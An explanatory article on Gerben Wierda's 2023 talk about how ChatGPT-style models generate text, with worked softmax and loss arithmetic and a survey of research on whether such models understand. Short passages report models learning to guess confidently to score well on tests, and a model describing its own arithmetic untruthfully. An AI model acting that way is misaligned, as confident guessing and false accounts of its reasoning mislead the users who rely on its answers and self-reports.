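# Gerben Wierda's talk "What everyone should understand about ChatGPT and friends"

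## The talk, its audience and its reception

The Dutch IT architect Gerben Wierda gave the talk "What everyone should understand about ChatGPT and friends" in London on 10 October 2023, at a conference for people who plan the IT and working processes of large organisations. He set out to explain, without the mathematics, how ChatGPT and similar systems handle language, why they make mistakes, and what to expect of them in future. A video of the talk later appeared on YouTube.

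"ChatGPT and friends" is Wierda's name for ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, and similar generative AI systems. ChatGPT uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a very big calculation with adjustable numbers in it. ChatGPT writes its answers by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. OpenAI built ChatGPT around its GPT models. The term "generative AI" also includes systems that make pictures or sound.

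### An architect among architects

Wierda came to the subject from IT rather than AI research. According to Iasa Global's short biography, *Gerben Wierda*, he was born in 1961 and is a lead architect at APG, which manages about 500 billion euros for roughly five million people in Dutch pension funds. Before that he was Lead Architect of the Dutch judiciary and head of the forensic IT department at the Dutch Forensic Institute.

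An enterprise architect plans how an organisation's processes, information and IT systems fit together. At a pension manager, for instance, the contribution records, payments and letters to members depend on one another, so somebody has to know what a change to one would break in the others. EAPAD's *Gerben Wierda*, a page on his two books, traces the discipline back to the 1980s, when organisations began to connect their computers in networks, and says that projects "still fail far too often."

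One of the books, *Mastering ArchiMate*, teaches a standard language for drawing models of an organisation and its IT. It also introduces technologies such as virtualisation and blockchain to readers unfamiliar with them, because the models make no sense otherwise. The other, *Chess and the Art of Enterprise Architecture*, challenges the hidden assumptions in his profession's methods. So by 2023 Wierda had long practice in explaining technology to people who would never build it, and in telling colleagues that a widely held view was wrong.

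Wierda does this writing in his own time, and he describes it on his website, R&A, as "extracurricular activities" alongside his job and family life. His views on AI are best read as his own, not APG's.

This background gives Wierda standing to speak about how big organisations adopt new IT and what goes wrong when they do, but it doesn't make him an authority on how language models work internally. The talk makes claims about both, and the technical ones have to be judged on their arguments and the research evidence.

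### The conference, and ChatGPT in its eleventh month

The Enterprise Architecture and Business Process & Management Conference Europe 2023 ran from 9 to 12 October and combined two conferences, one for enterprise architects and one for business process specialists. IRM UK's *Co-Located with the Business Process Management Conference Europe*, the organiser's event page, advertised four tracks and more than 45 sessions, and named the Bank of England, the Home Office, IBM, Petronas and Canada's Department of National Defence among the participating organisations. Such organisations buy IT on a large scale and use it for decades. According to the listing on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, delegates from 33 countries had attended the year before.

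Wierda's 45-minute slot began at 14:35 on the Tuesday. The final agenda from IRM UK (2023) lists three other sessions at the same time: one on turning strategy into priorities, one on digital change in banking, and one on why not to "put digital lipstick on a process pig". His audience had therefore chosen his session over others, and was presumably already interested in the subject.

AI was a minor topic at this conference. None of the keynotes had it in the title, but three sessions besides Wierda's did. A KPMG partner spoke on transforming business processes with AI. A company called FinTrU spoke on combining AI and people in the identity checks that financial firms run on their customers. A consultant and a researcher from Meta AI spoke on how to work with AI experts. Judging by the titles, Wierda's was the only one of the four sessions about explaining AI rather than using it.

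OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. By the following March, Loukides (2023) wrote in *What Are ChatGPT and Its Friends?* that it had been in the news "almost constantly" since. People were asking it for letters, stories and product descriptions for catalogues. GPT-4, a stronger model, came out on 14 March 2023. Six days before Wierda's talk, a speaker at BCS, the British professional body for IT, presented figures on ChatGPT's growth. According to the slides (Decision Evaluation, 2023), it had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months, while Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million. These figures are rough, since the speaker took them from a statistics website. The same slides put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at one billion dollars in 2019 and ten billion in 2023, and mention that Microsoft had built ChatGPT into its search engine,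 Bing.

The last item probably mattered most to the audience. An organisation that decided against ChatGPT could still get the technology through software it already used. Its architects would have to give an opinion on it whether or not anyone had explained it to them.

### "Non-technical but correct"

When he announced the video, Wierda said that some existing explanations go into the transformer architecture, the neural-network design behind the T in GPT, which he called "completely irrelevant for most of us". Many others, he said, talk about results, "good, bad, or imagined". He intended the talk to fill the gap between the two by "addressing the technology in a non-technical but correct way".

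This middle level of explanation would be useful to, for example, a hypothetical architect at a pension manager who has to advise on whether a chatbot may answer members' questions about early retirement. It would help the architect to know whether the system looks up the rule, calculates the answer, or produces the kind of sentence that usually follows such a question, because each of these fails in its own way and calls for its own safeguard. Examples of impressive answers and bad mistakes show that the system can get such questions right or wrong, but they don't help the architect predict how it will handle the next one. A lecture on the layers of a transformer would not help much either.

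Architects already handle most technology this way. They need to know that a database will complete a payment entirely or not at all, but not how it arranges data on the disk. If the description at that level is right, they can build on it.

Architects also have to pass the explanation on. In a post on R&A about the psychology of the profession, Wierda writes that advisers need to know what they are talking about and also be able to convince others. An architect can repeat an explanation to a board if it takes half an hour and uses no algebra. Any errors would be passed on too, so "correct" is the more important part of "non-technical but correct".

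An account of this kind leaves out how the network turns a text into probabilities, how training sets the numbers inside it, and how a company then tunes the model to behave like a helpful assistant. Without these details, a listener can still understand why a fluent answer may be false, but three other things are harder to understand.

Knowing the cause of a mistake doesn't tell anyone how often it occurs, whether in one answer in three or one in a thousand. That difference is crucial for the early-retirement chatbot. The only way to find the error rate is to measure it, and the measurement has to be repeated for every new model.

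"Completely irrelevant" seems too strong when it comes to choosing between systems, at least for this audience. The technical design affects how much text a model can take in at once, what it costs to run, and whether an organisation can run it on its own machines. Somebody on the architect's team has to understand those things, even if most users never will.

Wierda promised to tell viewers what "we may expect from this technology in the future", and an outside description is weakest on that question. It can be accurate about what a system does today without showing whether a given weakness is inherent in the technology or specific to the versions on sale in October 2023. Telling the two apart requires either the inside view or waiting to see how later versions perform.

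### From conference room to YouTube

Wierda's announcement lists what a viewer will understand by the end of the talk, and each item builds on the one before. The list starts with what the models "really do in a practical sense" when they handle language, then moves to how impressive they are, how their errors come about (with a practical example), and what this means for the future. The video's YouTube description links to the separate sections and subjects.

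Wierda explains the mechanism first and then derives both the successes and the errors from it. If he had opened with a collection of blunders, listeners could have replied that the next version would fix them. With his order, anyone who wants to dismiss the errors has to say what is wrong with his account of the mechanism. If that account is wrong, however, the forecast at the end is unsupported.

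IRM UK's agenda lists the session as "What Every Architect Should Understand About Generative AI (ChatGPT And Friends)". The published title has "everyone" instead of "every architect" and omits "generative AI". The wider title is fair enough because nothing in the framing was specific to architects, though Wierda prepared the talk for a room full of them. Loukides had used the similar phrase "ChatGPT and its friends" in a title at the technology publisher O'Reilly seven months earlier.

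The video contains the presentation and one exchange from the questions afterwards. Wierda published it with a few paragraphs of text that introduce the talk's subject but not its argument. He asked viewers who liked the talk to share it as widely as possible, in the hope of having "some impact". IRM UK reposted the text on its website, but this is weak evidence of how the talk was received, since Qwoted lists Wierda as a member of the conference's advisory board.

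### What people made of it

The only recorded reaction from the audience comes from Wierda himself, who reports that an attendee said at the end, "You made my head explode a bit. Why isn't this story everywhere?" There is no reason to doubt that someone said this, but it is the reaction of one unnamed listener, and Wierda chose to quote it while promoting the video of his talk.

The attendee's question still deserves an answer, because parts of the story were already circulating. The BCS slides by Decision Evaluation from the week before compare ChatGPT to predictive text, describe it as guessing which fragments should come next, and call GPT-4 "more accurate, but still probabilistic". In March, Loukides had opened his piece by asking what ChatGPT is, how it works, what it can do and what the risks are. Those questions fairly describe the gap Wierda wanted to fill, so the gap was smaller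 than the announcement suggests. The step from the mechanism to its consequences seems to have struck the attendee. "It predicts the next word" was a common phrase by late 2023, but people could repeat it without asking what it implies about the answers that happen to be right.

There are no known reviews of the talk by anyone unconnected with Wierda or the conference, and no known citations of it in other people's work. Wierda did find outside readers for a 2024 blog post, which argued that ChatGPT shortens texts rather than summarising them. *Worth Reading* (2024), on the networking blog ipSpace.net, recommended the post that May. In July, the writer Ben Werdmuller linked to it under its own title, *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, and warned newsrooms that were considering using AI to extract the main points of articles. Neither recommendation mentions the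 talk.

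## How the talk explains text generation

Wierda explains text generation as repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. At each step the model calculates how likely every possible next piece is, one of them is added to the end, and the process repeats. No transcript of the talk is known, so it is uncertain how Wierda illustrated this on stage. He had already illustrated it in a Dutch column for the IT magazine Computable, soon after ChatGPT came out.

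The column starts with a smartphone, which suggests a few likely words as its owner types. Someone who keeps accepting the most likely suggestion gets a rambling sentence about the whole time and a museum. Wierda explains that the phone offered "tijd" (time) after "hele" (whole) because "de hele tijd" is a common phrase, and then "en" (and) because "tijd en zin" (time and inclination) is common too. Each word follows normally from the one before it, but the sentence is nonsense. Wierda wrote that ChatGPT works the same way with far more data and statistics, and called it autocomplete "on steroids".

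The comparison describes the procedure correctly but understates how much text each prediction takes into account. The phone in the example seems to use only the last word or two, whereas an LLM uses the user's prompt and the whole answer so far, which is why ChatGPT's sentences are coherent. The column also describes ChatGPT as distilling word combinations from a "databank". This is misleading because an LLM has no store of sentences to search, only parameters, which are numbers set during training.

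### Tokens and the loop

The pieces of text are tokens, which OpenAI describes as "common sequences of characters found in text" (quoted in Idaho Pressbooks' *How Large Language Models (LLMs) like ChatGPT Work*). A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Virtuelle Akademie's *LLMs* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words.

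Designers choose where to cut text into tokens. They have to decide, for example, whether "Such" and "such" are the same word and whether a comma is a word, two questions from University of Illinois course notes. Every token then gets a number, and the model works only with the numbers. If "pension" is a single token, the model receives one number instead of seven letters. The programmer Willison (2024) noted that tokens help explain why the LLMs of the time had trouble reversing a string of letters and doing arithmetic.

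A month after Wierda's talk, Bosselut (2023), in *ChatGPT & the Future of Generative AI*, showed the loop to an audience in Lausanne with the words "Antoine is giving a presentation at the". The loop added "Education", then "Workshop", then a full stop. In Bosselut's slides, the model only calculates probabilities and "a separate algorithm" picks the word, two jobs that popular accounts tend to merge. The loop runs until it produces a special token that marks the end of the text, and no step compares the answer with the facts.

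### From scores to a choice

A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the context is "The fund pays your pension every" and only four tokens can follow: "month", "year", "week" and "banana". The model gives each a score, here 4, 2, 1 and −2. (A real model scores many thousands of tokens at every step.) A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all the tokens

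Here exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. With T = 1, the four exponentials are 54.6, 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which add up to 64.8. The probability of "month" is therefore 54.6 ÷ 64.8, or 84.2%.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| month | 4 | 98.0% | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| year | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 22.4% |
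| week | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| banana | −2 | 0.0006% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely candidate and a high one spreads it more evenly, but the order of the candidates never changes. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) write in their lecture notes *Text Generation* that very uneven distributions lead to repetitive text and very flat ones to incoherent text. Their example, generated by Mistral-7B at a temperature of 3, starts with a professor on the phone and soon reads "one half a planet west? and one hour in Moscow".

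The simplest way to choose a token is to always take the most likely one. Chatbots usually sample instead, picking at random according to the probabilities, so "year" would come up about once in nine tries at T = 1. This is why the same question can get different answers. Sampling also makes the many unlikely, bad candidates a problem. If every step carried a 0.2% risk of a blunder like "banana", a 300-token answer would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one.

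Operators therefore often cut off the tail before sampling. *Large Language Models*, a 2026 University of Washington lecture, compares the methods on the opening "The city of Paris is". Sampling from all tokens yields "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability. With that share at 90%, the sentence continues with the city's stunning architecture. In the pension example, the same setting would leave only "month" and "year".

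None of this makes an answer true. If the fund in the example pays once a year, "month" is wrong, and lowering the temperature makes the model give that wrong answer more often. An architect who wants consistent answers can ask for a low temperature, but correct answers require better scores.

### How training sets the parameters

The model calculates the scores from its parameters, which are set by training on existing text. Training software hides the next token, has the model assign probabilities to the candidates, compares them with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it.

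The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. If the text in the example continues with "month", the loss is −ln 0.842, or 0.17. For "year" it is 2.17, and for "banana" 6.17. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the true token a probability near 1, and it rises steeply as that probability falls.

If the true token was "year", the adjustment raises its score and lowers the scores of the other tokens. It lowers the score of "month" the most because "month" had most of the probability. Each adjustment is tiny, and it also changes the model's predictions for other sentences, since they all depend on the same parameters.

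In *The ins-and-outs of Large Language Models*, the computational linguist Fokkens puts a human lifetime of language on the order of a hundred million words and the training set of GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT's models, at about 300 billion, or some 3,000 lifetimes. The basic idea behind these models is much older, and Fokkens traces it to Claude Shannon's work in 1948.

### From text predictor to chatbot

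A model that has had only this training continues text, which isn't the same as answering a question. Given "At what age can I retire?", it may well produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on websites.

OpenAI and other developers correct this in further rounds of training. First, people write example conversations, and the model learns to predict the helpful replies in them, with the same loss as before. Then people compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. This second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The finished chatbot still runs the loop. A conversation is one long text with markers for whose turn it is, and the model continues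 it from the point where the assistant's turn begins.

Human feedback makes it slightly inaccurate to describe an LLM as a predictor of text. After it, the 84% for "month" no longer estimates how often "month" would follow in the world's writing, because it also reflects what human raters liked. A rater who doesn't know the pension rules may like a well-written wrong answer. Fokkens sums up the product as "Trained for plausible sequence, optimized for pleasantness, Truth is a by product".

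### The pull of the parameters and the pull of the context

This training ends before a user types anything. The parameters then stay fixed, as the explainer *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* points out, and the model continues whatever tokens the user provides. After the talk, Wierda began describing the output as the result of two pulls, one from the parameters and one from the context.

The parameters influence the output most when a model has memorised something. A comment that appears to be Wierda's, under a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, uses Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 as the example. A model asked for the poem that compares a loved one to a summer's day reproduces it perfectly. The request contains none of the poem's lines, so the wording has to come from the parameters. Usually, sampling from them produces a remix of the training text rather than a copy.

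An example in Fokkens's slides shows how context affects the generated text. A user told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Because the word was invented, its meaning could only come from the prompt.

The distinction between parameters and context is useful when the two disagree. For example, a pension fund with an unusual early-retirement age might have a chatbot with the fund's rules in its context. The parameters reflect many documents that give the usual age, so the answer may drift towards it. An architect can test for this by asking about the rules that differ from those of other funds.

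"Pull" is a metaphor. The model runs one calculation rather than mixing two separate answers, and its parameters also determine how it uses the context. GPT-3 could use a definition it had just received only because training had set its parameters in a way that made this possible.

### The part in between

Wierda deliberately left out how the network gets from the context to the scores. A book chapter published by Manning outlines the steps. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers that captures some of its meaning, and adds information about its position. Many layers of calculation then refine these lists using a mechanism called attention, which picks out the parts of the context that matter for each token. The final layer converts the result into probabilities.

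Fokkens illustrates attention with the incomplete sentence "The journalist talked to Sara about ... book". To fill the gap with "her" or "his", the network needs information about who might own the book. The gap's list of numbers acts as a query for a suitable person, and the lists for "journalist" and "Sara" match it to different degrees. "Sara" best matches the query for a woman, which makes "her" a more likely prediction.

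The omission matters most for forecasts. A model that continues "37 + 58 =" with "95" may have memorised the sum or added the numbers somewhere in its layers, and the loop looks the same from outside in both cases. The essay *Against LLM Reductionism* argues that although developers mostly train LLMs to predict the next token, this doesn't reveal how the models work inside or which abilities such training can produce. Knowing how the loop works is also not enough to settle whether prediction can ever amount to understanding.

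### What has changed since 2023

MIT Sloan now notes on its 2023 ChatGPT explainer that "the principles remain relevant, but the technology has evolved." The same is true of Wierda's account. Models still use the loop in 2026, but developers train them differently and have built much more around them.

Training has changed the most since 2023. According to heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026*, about an international expert assessment, improvements in ability come increasingly from post-training, the refinement that follows the main training on text. Much of this is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, software checks which ones succeed, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Describing LLMs as imitators of existing text leaves out this kind of training, which doesn't require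 anyone to have written the solution beforehand.

This training produced the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, eleven months after the talk. *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry* reports that it beat the company's earlier GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems.

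The loop helps explain why writing out steps works. Each step becomes part of the context, so later tokens can build on it, and a hard problem gets more calculation than an easy one. Users can often set how much reasoning a model does. In a comparison by Willison, one of Google's Gemini 4 models used 5,311 output tokens at its "high" reasoning level and 31,477 (about 24,000 words by the rule of thumb) at the level above.

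Treating these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer is risky. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment on openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of them barely lowered performance. An organisation shouldn't use the model's written reasoning to justify a decision to a regulator.

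Models could also do some of their reasoning without writing it out. Researchers have built models that reason in internal numbers instead of tokens. In a comment thread on his newsletter, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka wrote that no notable open-weight model that he knew of had adopted the method, but another commenter said many providers were already moving towards it.

A model can use search and other tools by writing tokens that form a request, such as a search query or a sum for a calculator. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues generating tokens from there. In Wierda's later terms, tools strengthen the pull of the context, but they don't guarantee that the search finds the right page or that the answer follows it. Fokkens, citing an investigation of faulty citations in AI search, warns that retrieval "doesn't solve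 the problem".

A version of the early-retirement chatbot built in 2026 can look up the fund's rule and have a program calculate the date, instead of only producing a plausible sentence. The loop still writes the search query, picks the numbers for the calculation and words the reply, so any of those steps can introduce a mistake even when the rule book and the calculator are right.

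## Approximating language and understanding it

Wierda holds that ChatGPT produces its mistakes and its correct answers by the same procedure, and concludes that it approximates understanding without having any. When he announced the video, he promised a practical example of how an error arises. No known written account of the talk identifies the example, but a later paper contains one that fits his explanation well.

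In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. Over three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Token prediction explains this. In most text, a date follows a request for a birthday, so the model is likely to produce one. DeepSeek-V3's parameters presumably held little information about this birthday, so many dates were about equally likely and each run picked a different one. For Albert Einstein's birthday, the same procedure would almost certainly produce the correct answer, 14 March, because many documents give that date next to his name.

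### The argument from errors

The argument is clearest in a comment, apparently by Wierda, under a post by Marcus. "These systems do not make errors", the commenter writes, because every continuation is "correct from the viewpoint of token statistics". The commenter concludes that the systems can't tell right continuations from wrong ones by their meaning. They produce an approximation, good or bad, of the result of human understanding. The commenter considers the problem unsolvable because the statistics are only "weakly related" to what they stand in for.

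Wierda argues that systems like ChatGPT produce right and wrong answers by the same process, so a wrong answer is not a malfunction. From this he concludes that the systems only approximate what understanding would produce.

The first step is correct, as the birthday example shows. Whether the second is correct depends on what the system is for. DeepSeek-V3 worked perfectly if it is meant to sample from the probabilities it has calculated, but its developer trained and sells it to answer questions, and by that standard it failed three times.

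A continuation can be wrong even by the standard of token statistics. Another commenter under the same post likes to ask LLMs which country the actor Albert Einstein was born in. The American actor Albert Brooks was born Albert Einstein, but the commenter finds that models ignore the word "actor" and answer about the physicist. Suppose that "the United States" follows 95% of the time in texts about the actor, but a model gives it a probability of only 20%. The model is then wrong about the statistics as well as the fact. When "the United States" does follow, the model's loss is 1.61 (−ln 0.20), compared with 0.05 for a model that gives it 95%. Every output is "correct from the viewpoint of token statistics" only if the standard is the model's own probabilities, in which case no output could be incorrect.

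The third step doesn't follow from the first two. A doctor's good and bad diagnoses also come from one process, but nobody concludes from this that the doctor doesn't understand medicine. A third commenter imagines a program that predicts whether people live to 70 by checking if the last digit of their weight is odd or even. It will often be right too. The doctor and the program each produce right and wrong answers by a single method, but only the doctor's method responds to the facts that matter for the answer.

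Wierda's conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that learning to predict text can't produce a process like the doctor's. The comment supports this premise by pointing to tokens. Its author finds that people who hear that a model predicts words imagine it handling meaningful units, when it actually handles "meaningless character sequences". He calls the explanation in terms of words a "Lie to Children", Terry Pratchett's phrase for a false simplification that is good enough to start with.

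This is good advice for teaching but weak support for the premise. Many tokens are whole words, and the network represents each with a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. People also understand text even though its individual letters have no meaning on their own.

### "Failed approximation"

Three weeks after the talk, on 1 November 2023, Wierda published a follow-up called "The hidden meaning of the errors of ChatGPT and friends". Another of Marcus's posts has a comment, also apparently by Wierda, that links to the follow-up and gives its main idea, which is that calling an output an "error" or a "hallucination" suggests that the system normally understands and occasionally slips. The commenter compares this to a remark he takes from the Dutch writer Godfried Bomans, that saying "For me, Jews are people too" implies that one could think otherwise. He proposes "failed approximations"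 instead, as a reminder that the correct answers are approximations too.

OpenAI shared some of this worry. The commenter quotes a footnote from the GPT-4 documentation in which the company admits that the term "hallucinations" may suggest a human-like system and give people a wrong picture of how the model learns. The commenter wishes OpenAI had attached the same warning to "understanding".

*How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) also rejects "hallucination", along with its two main alternatives, "confabulation" and "bullshitting". All three words come from human psychology. People hallucinate when they perceive something that isn't there, confabulate when they fill a gap in memory without noticing, and bullshit when they don't care whether what they say is true. "Failed approximation" has the advantage of describing the output without implying a state of mind.

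The term can mislead, though, because an approximation is normally close to the real thing, as 3.14 is close to pi. The answer "3 July" is close to a true answer only in its form, but a listener who hears that a chatbot "approximates" may expect its answers to be roughly right. The term also assumes Wierda's conclusion that the correct answers are mere approximations, which is the point in dispute.

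"Error" also seems less misleading than Wierda suggests. People talk about errors in weather forecasts and thermometer readings without inferring that a thermometer understands heat. For the hypothetical architect reporting to a pension board, "wrong answer" is probably the best term, because it implies nothing about the inside of the system and keeps attention on the member who was told the wrong retirement date.

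### Why fluent text looks intelligent

Wierda had already explained in his column for Computable why so many people think the models understand when they don't. The online version has no date, but it mentions the ban on ChatGPT answers at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. That ban began in early December 2022, so the column probably appeared that month, ten months before the talk.

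Wierda argues that people use well-formed, fitting sentences as a shortcut for recognising intelligence. The shortcut works among humans, since somebody who talks coherently about pensions usually knows something about them. ChatGPT's sentences usually fit the question because it learned from text with real content, but Wierda warns that a fitting answer may still be unreliable. He ends by saying that the real issue is how unintelligent all people are, and gives the example of academics with doctorates who believe that lizards disguised as humans run the world.

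The psychological claim is plausible and has a long history. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, a program that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that people confided in it. ELIZA was a very simple program, so fluent conversation can give a false impression of understanding.

This is a reason to distrust the impression, but it isn't evidence that the impression is false in ChatGPT's case. Wierda also quotes ChatGPT's statement that, as a language model, it can't judge the quality of a paragraph. He notes that its makers had taken care over questions about ChatGPT itself, so the statement is weak evidence of what the system can do. Developers can train a model to claim an ability as well as to disclaim one.

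In a comment under the column, a reader called Jack objected that human feedback gives ChatGPT knowledge rather than just more data. He said he had tested it on questions whose answers he broadly knew, and was surprised how often it got to the essence. His test is better than judging by style, but someone who only broadly knows an answer can miss a wrong detail.

### Can prediction produce understanding?

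In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known argument against Wierda's premise. His example was a detective novel that stops just as the detective is about to name the culprit. Predicting the next word well requires following the plot. Common phrases help predict words like "the" and "of", but a model that relies on them alone will keep doing poorly on sentences like the detective's. Training that lowers the loss therefore favors internal mechanisms that track what the text is about.

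The argument shows that understanding would help a network predict text, but not that training produces understanding. A network might predict nearly as well using a great many shortcuts. Determining which it uses requires examining its internal workings.

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had the model Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly continued with "Austin". It could have done so because "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together, or because it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

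To find out, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network. It breaks the network's activity down into "features", patterns that each tend to go with one recognisable thing, such as Texas or state capitals. The researchers traced which features influenced the answer and found that the Texas features were active between "Dallas" and "Austin". They then left the prompt unchanged, but suppressed the Texas features in the model and activated the California features instead. The model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople".

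An association between the two city names could not have produced those results on its own. The model must have had one step that identified the state and another that used the result to find the capital. This is strong evidence against the idea that next-token training can produce only word association. In the same analysis, the researchers also found a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using that association as well. They got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is too few to assume that every correct answer has such a tidy explanation.

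Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it links the many ways a thing can appear in text to one internal feature. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it finds the rule behind separate facts instead of relying on a list of them. A model that adds numbers by a general method has reached the third level for addition, while one that has memorised sums hasn't. Under this scheme, a model can understand one subject and not another, which Wierda's all-or-nothing contrast rules out.

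Durt disputes a different part of Wierda's case, the idea that word statistics are only weakly related to meaning. Durt argues that LLMs model statistical patterns in how people use language, and that this use is intertwined with experience and understanding. People write "umbrella" near "rain" because they know about getting wet. The patterns in text then reflect understanding, which would explain why a system that copies them gets so much right. But that understanding belongs to the writers, so Wierda could accept Durt's argument and still call the model's output an approximation.

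### The evidence on Wierda's side

The classic defence of the premise is Bender and Koller's thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the two. Then the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

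Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone. ChatGPT would answer the bear question easily, because it was trained on far more text than two people's messages. Bender and Koller could reply that it is still only repeating what others wrote about bears. The thought experiment also fits newer models less well, because their training goes beyond form and can include feedback from something other than text, such as whether a program the model wrote ran.

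Experiments provide firmer support. In September 2023, weeks before the talk, McCoy and colleagues published *Embers of Autoregression*, which tested GPT-4 on a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Decoding is equally easy for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely and only 13% when it was unlikely. It was evidently relying on what sentences usually look like when it should have been applying the rule, as Wierda's account would predict. The group later found that the reasoning model o1 did much better but was still more accurate when the right answer was likely text.

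In the comments under Marcus's post, a developer describes a similar problem. He gave LLMs batches of 20 words and asked them to mark each as English or not. They got most right but rejected "run", "about" and "what", and accepted "svidnteezigpq". He names no model and gives no error rate, so his anecdote only illustrates the problem.

Models can also reach a right answer by a different method from the one they describe. For example, Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 that many of the written steps in mathematics answers had little effect on the result. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another calculated that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

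The addition was sound, and people are often wrong about how they do things too. But the false account matters because people usually check whether somebody has understood something by asking for an explanation. A pension adviser who can explain a calculation has probably done it properly. A good explanation from a chatbot is much weaker evidence, so the organisation has to test the calculations directly.

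### A dispute about a word, and several about facts

Some of this disagreement would remain even if we knew exactly how the models work. If understanding means having an internal grasp of how things are connected and using it in new cases, the Dallas experiment is a small example of it. If understanding requires conscious experience or an intention to communicate, swapping Texas for California is irrelevant. Wierda doesn't define the word in the comments, but he writes there that approximating the result of understanding isn't understanding, so correct answers alone wouldn't persuade him.

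Other parts of the disagreement are about facts that can be tested: whether a model's answer changes when a relevant detail changes but stays the same when only the wording changes, whether the model handles a case unlike anything in its training text, and whether it can detect when information is missing. The results differ between models and between subjects. The architect can test the early-retirement chatbot without taking a position on understanding, by changing the member's date of birth, then rephrasing the question, then leaving out the date to see whether the chatbot asks for it.

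Wierda's statement that the systems can't tell right from wrong continuations is also partly an empirical claim, and as a general claim it is wrong. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that, before the final rounds of training, the probabilities the model gave to its answers on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right. The final training made this match worse. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names switched them off. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers interfered with these features, it made up a sport for Batkin. The signal is crude, because recognising a name isn't the same as knowing the answer, but it means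 a model can base its response on more than plausibility.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucination in two stages. The first concerns the main training on text. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so where sorting is hard, some false output is unavoidable. The researchers prove that the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting. Birthdays are hard to sort because no pattern links a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with only this training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

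So far this supports Wierda. Falsehoods come from ordinary statistical learning and would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. More text helps only if it repeats the rare facts.

In the second stage, Kalai and colleagues ask why later training doesn't remove the problem. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so a model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess.

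Their remedy is to change the marking. The test states a confidence threshold t, gives nothing for "I don't know", and deducts t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. Guessing a birthday then loses almost three points on average, so declining to answer is the better choice.

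Kalai and colleagues point out that a system which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Such a system would have no understanding either. So even if Wierda is right that LLMs don't understand, it doesn't follow that the problem of their false statements is "unsolvable", as he says.

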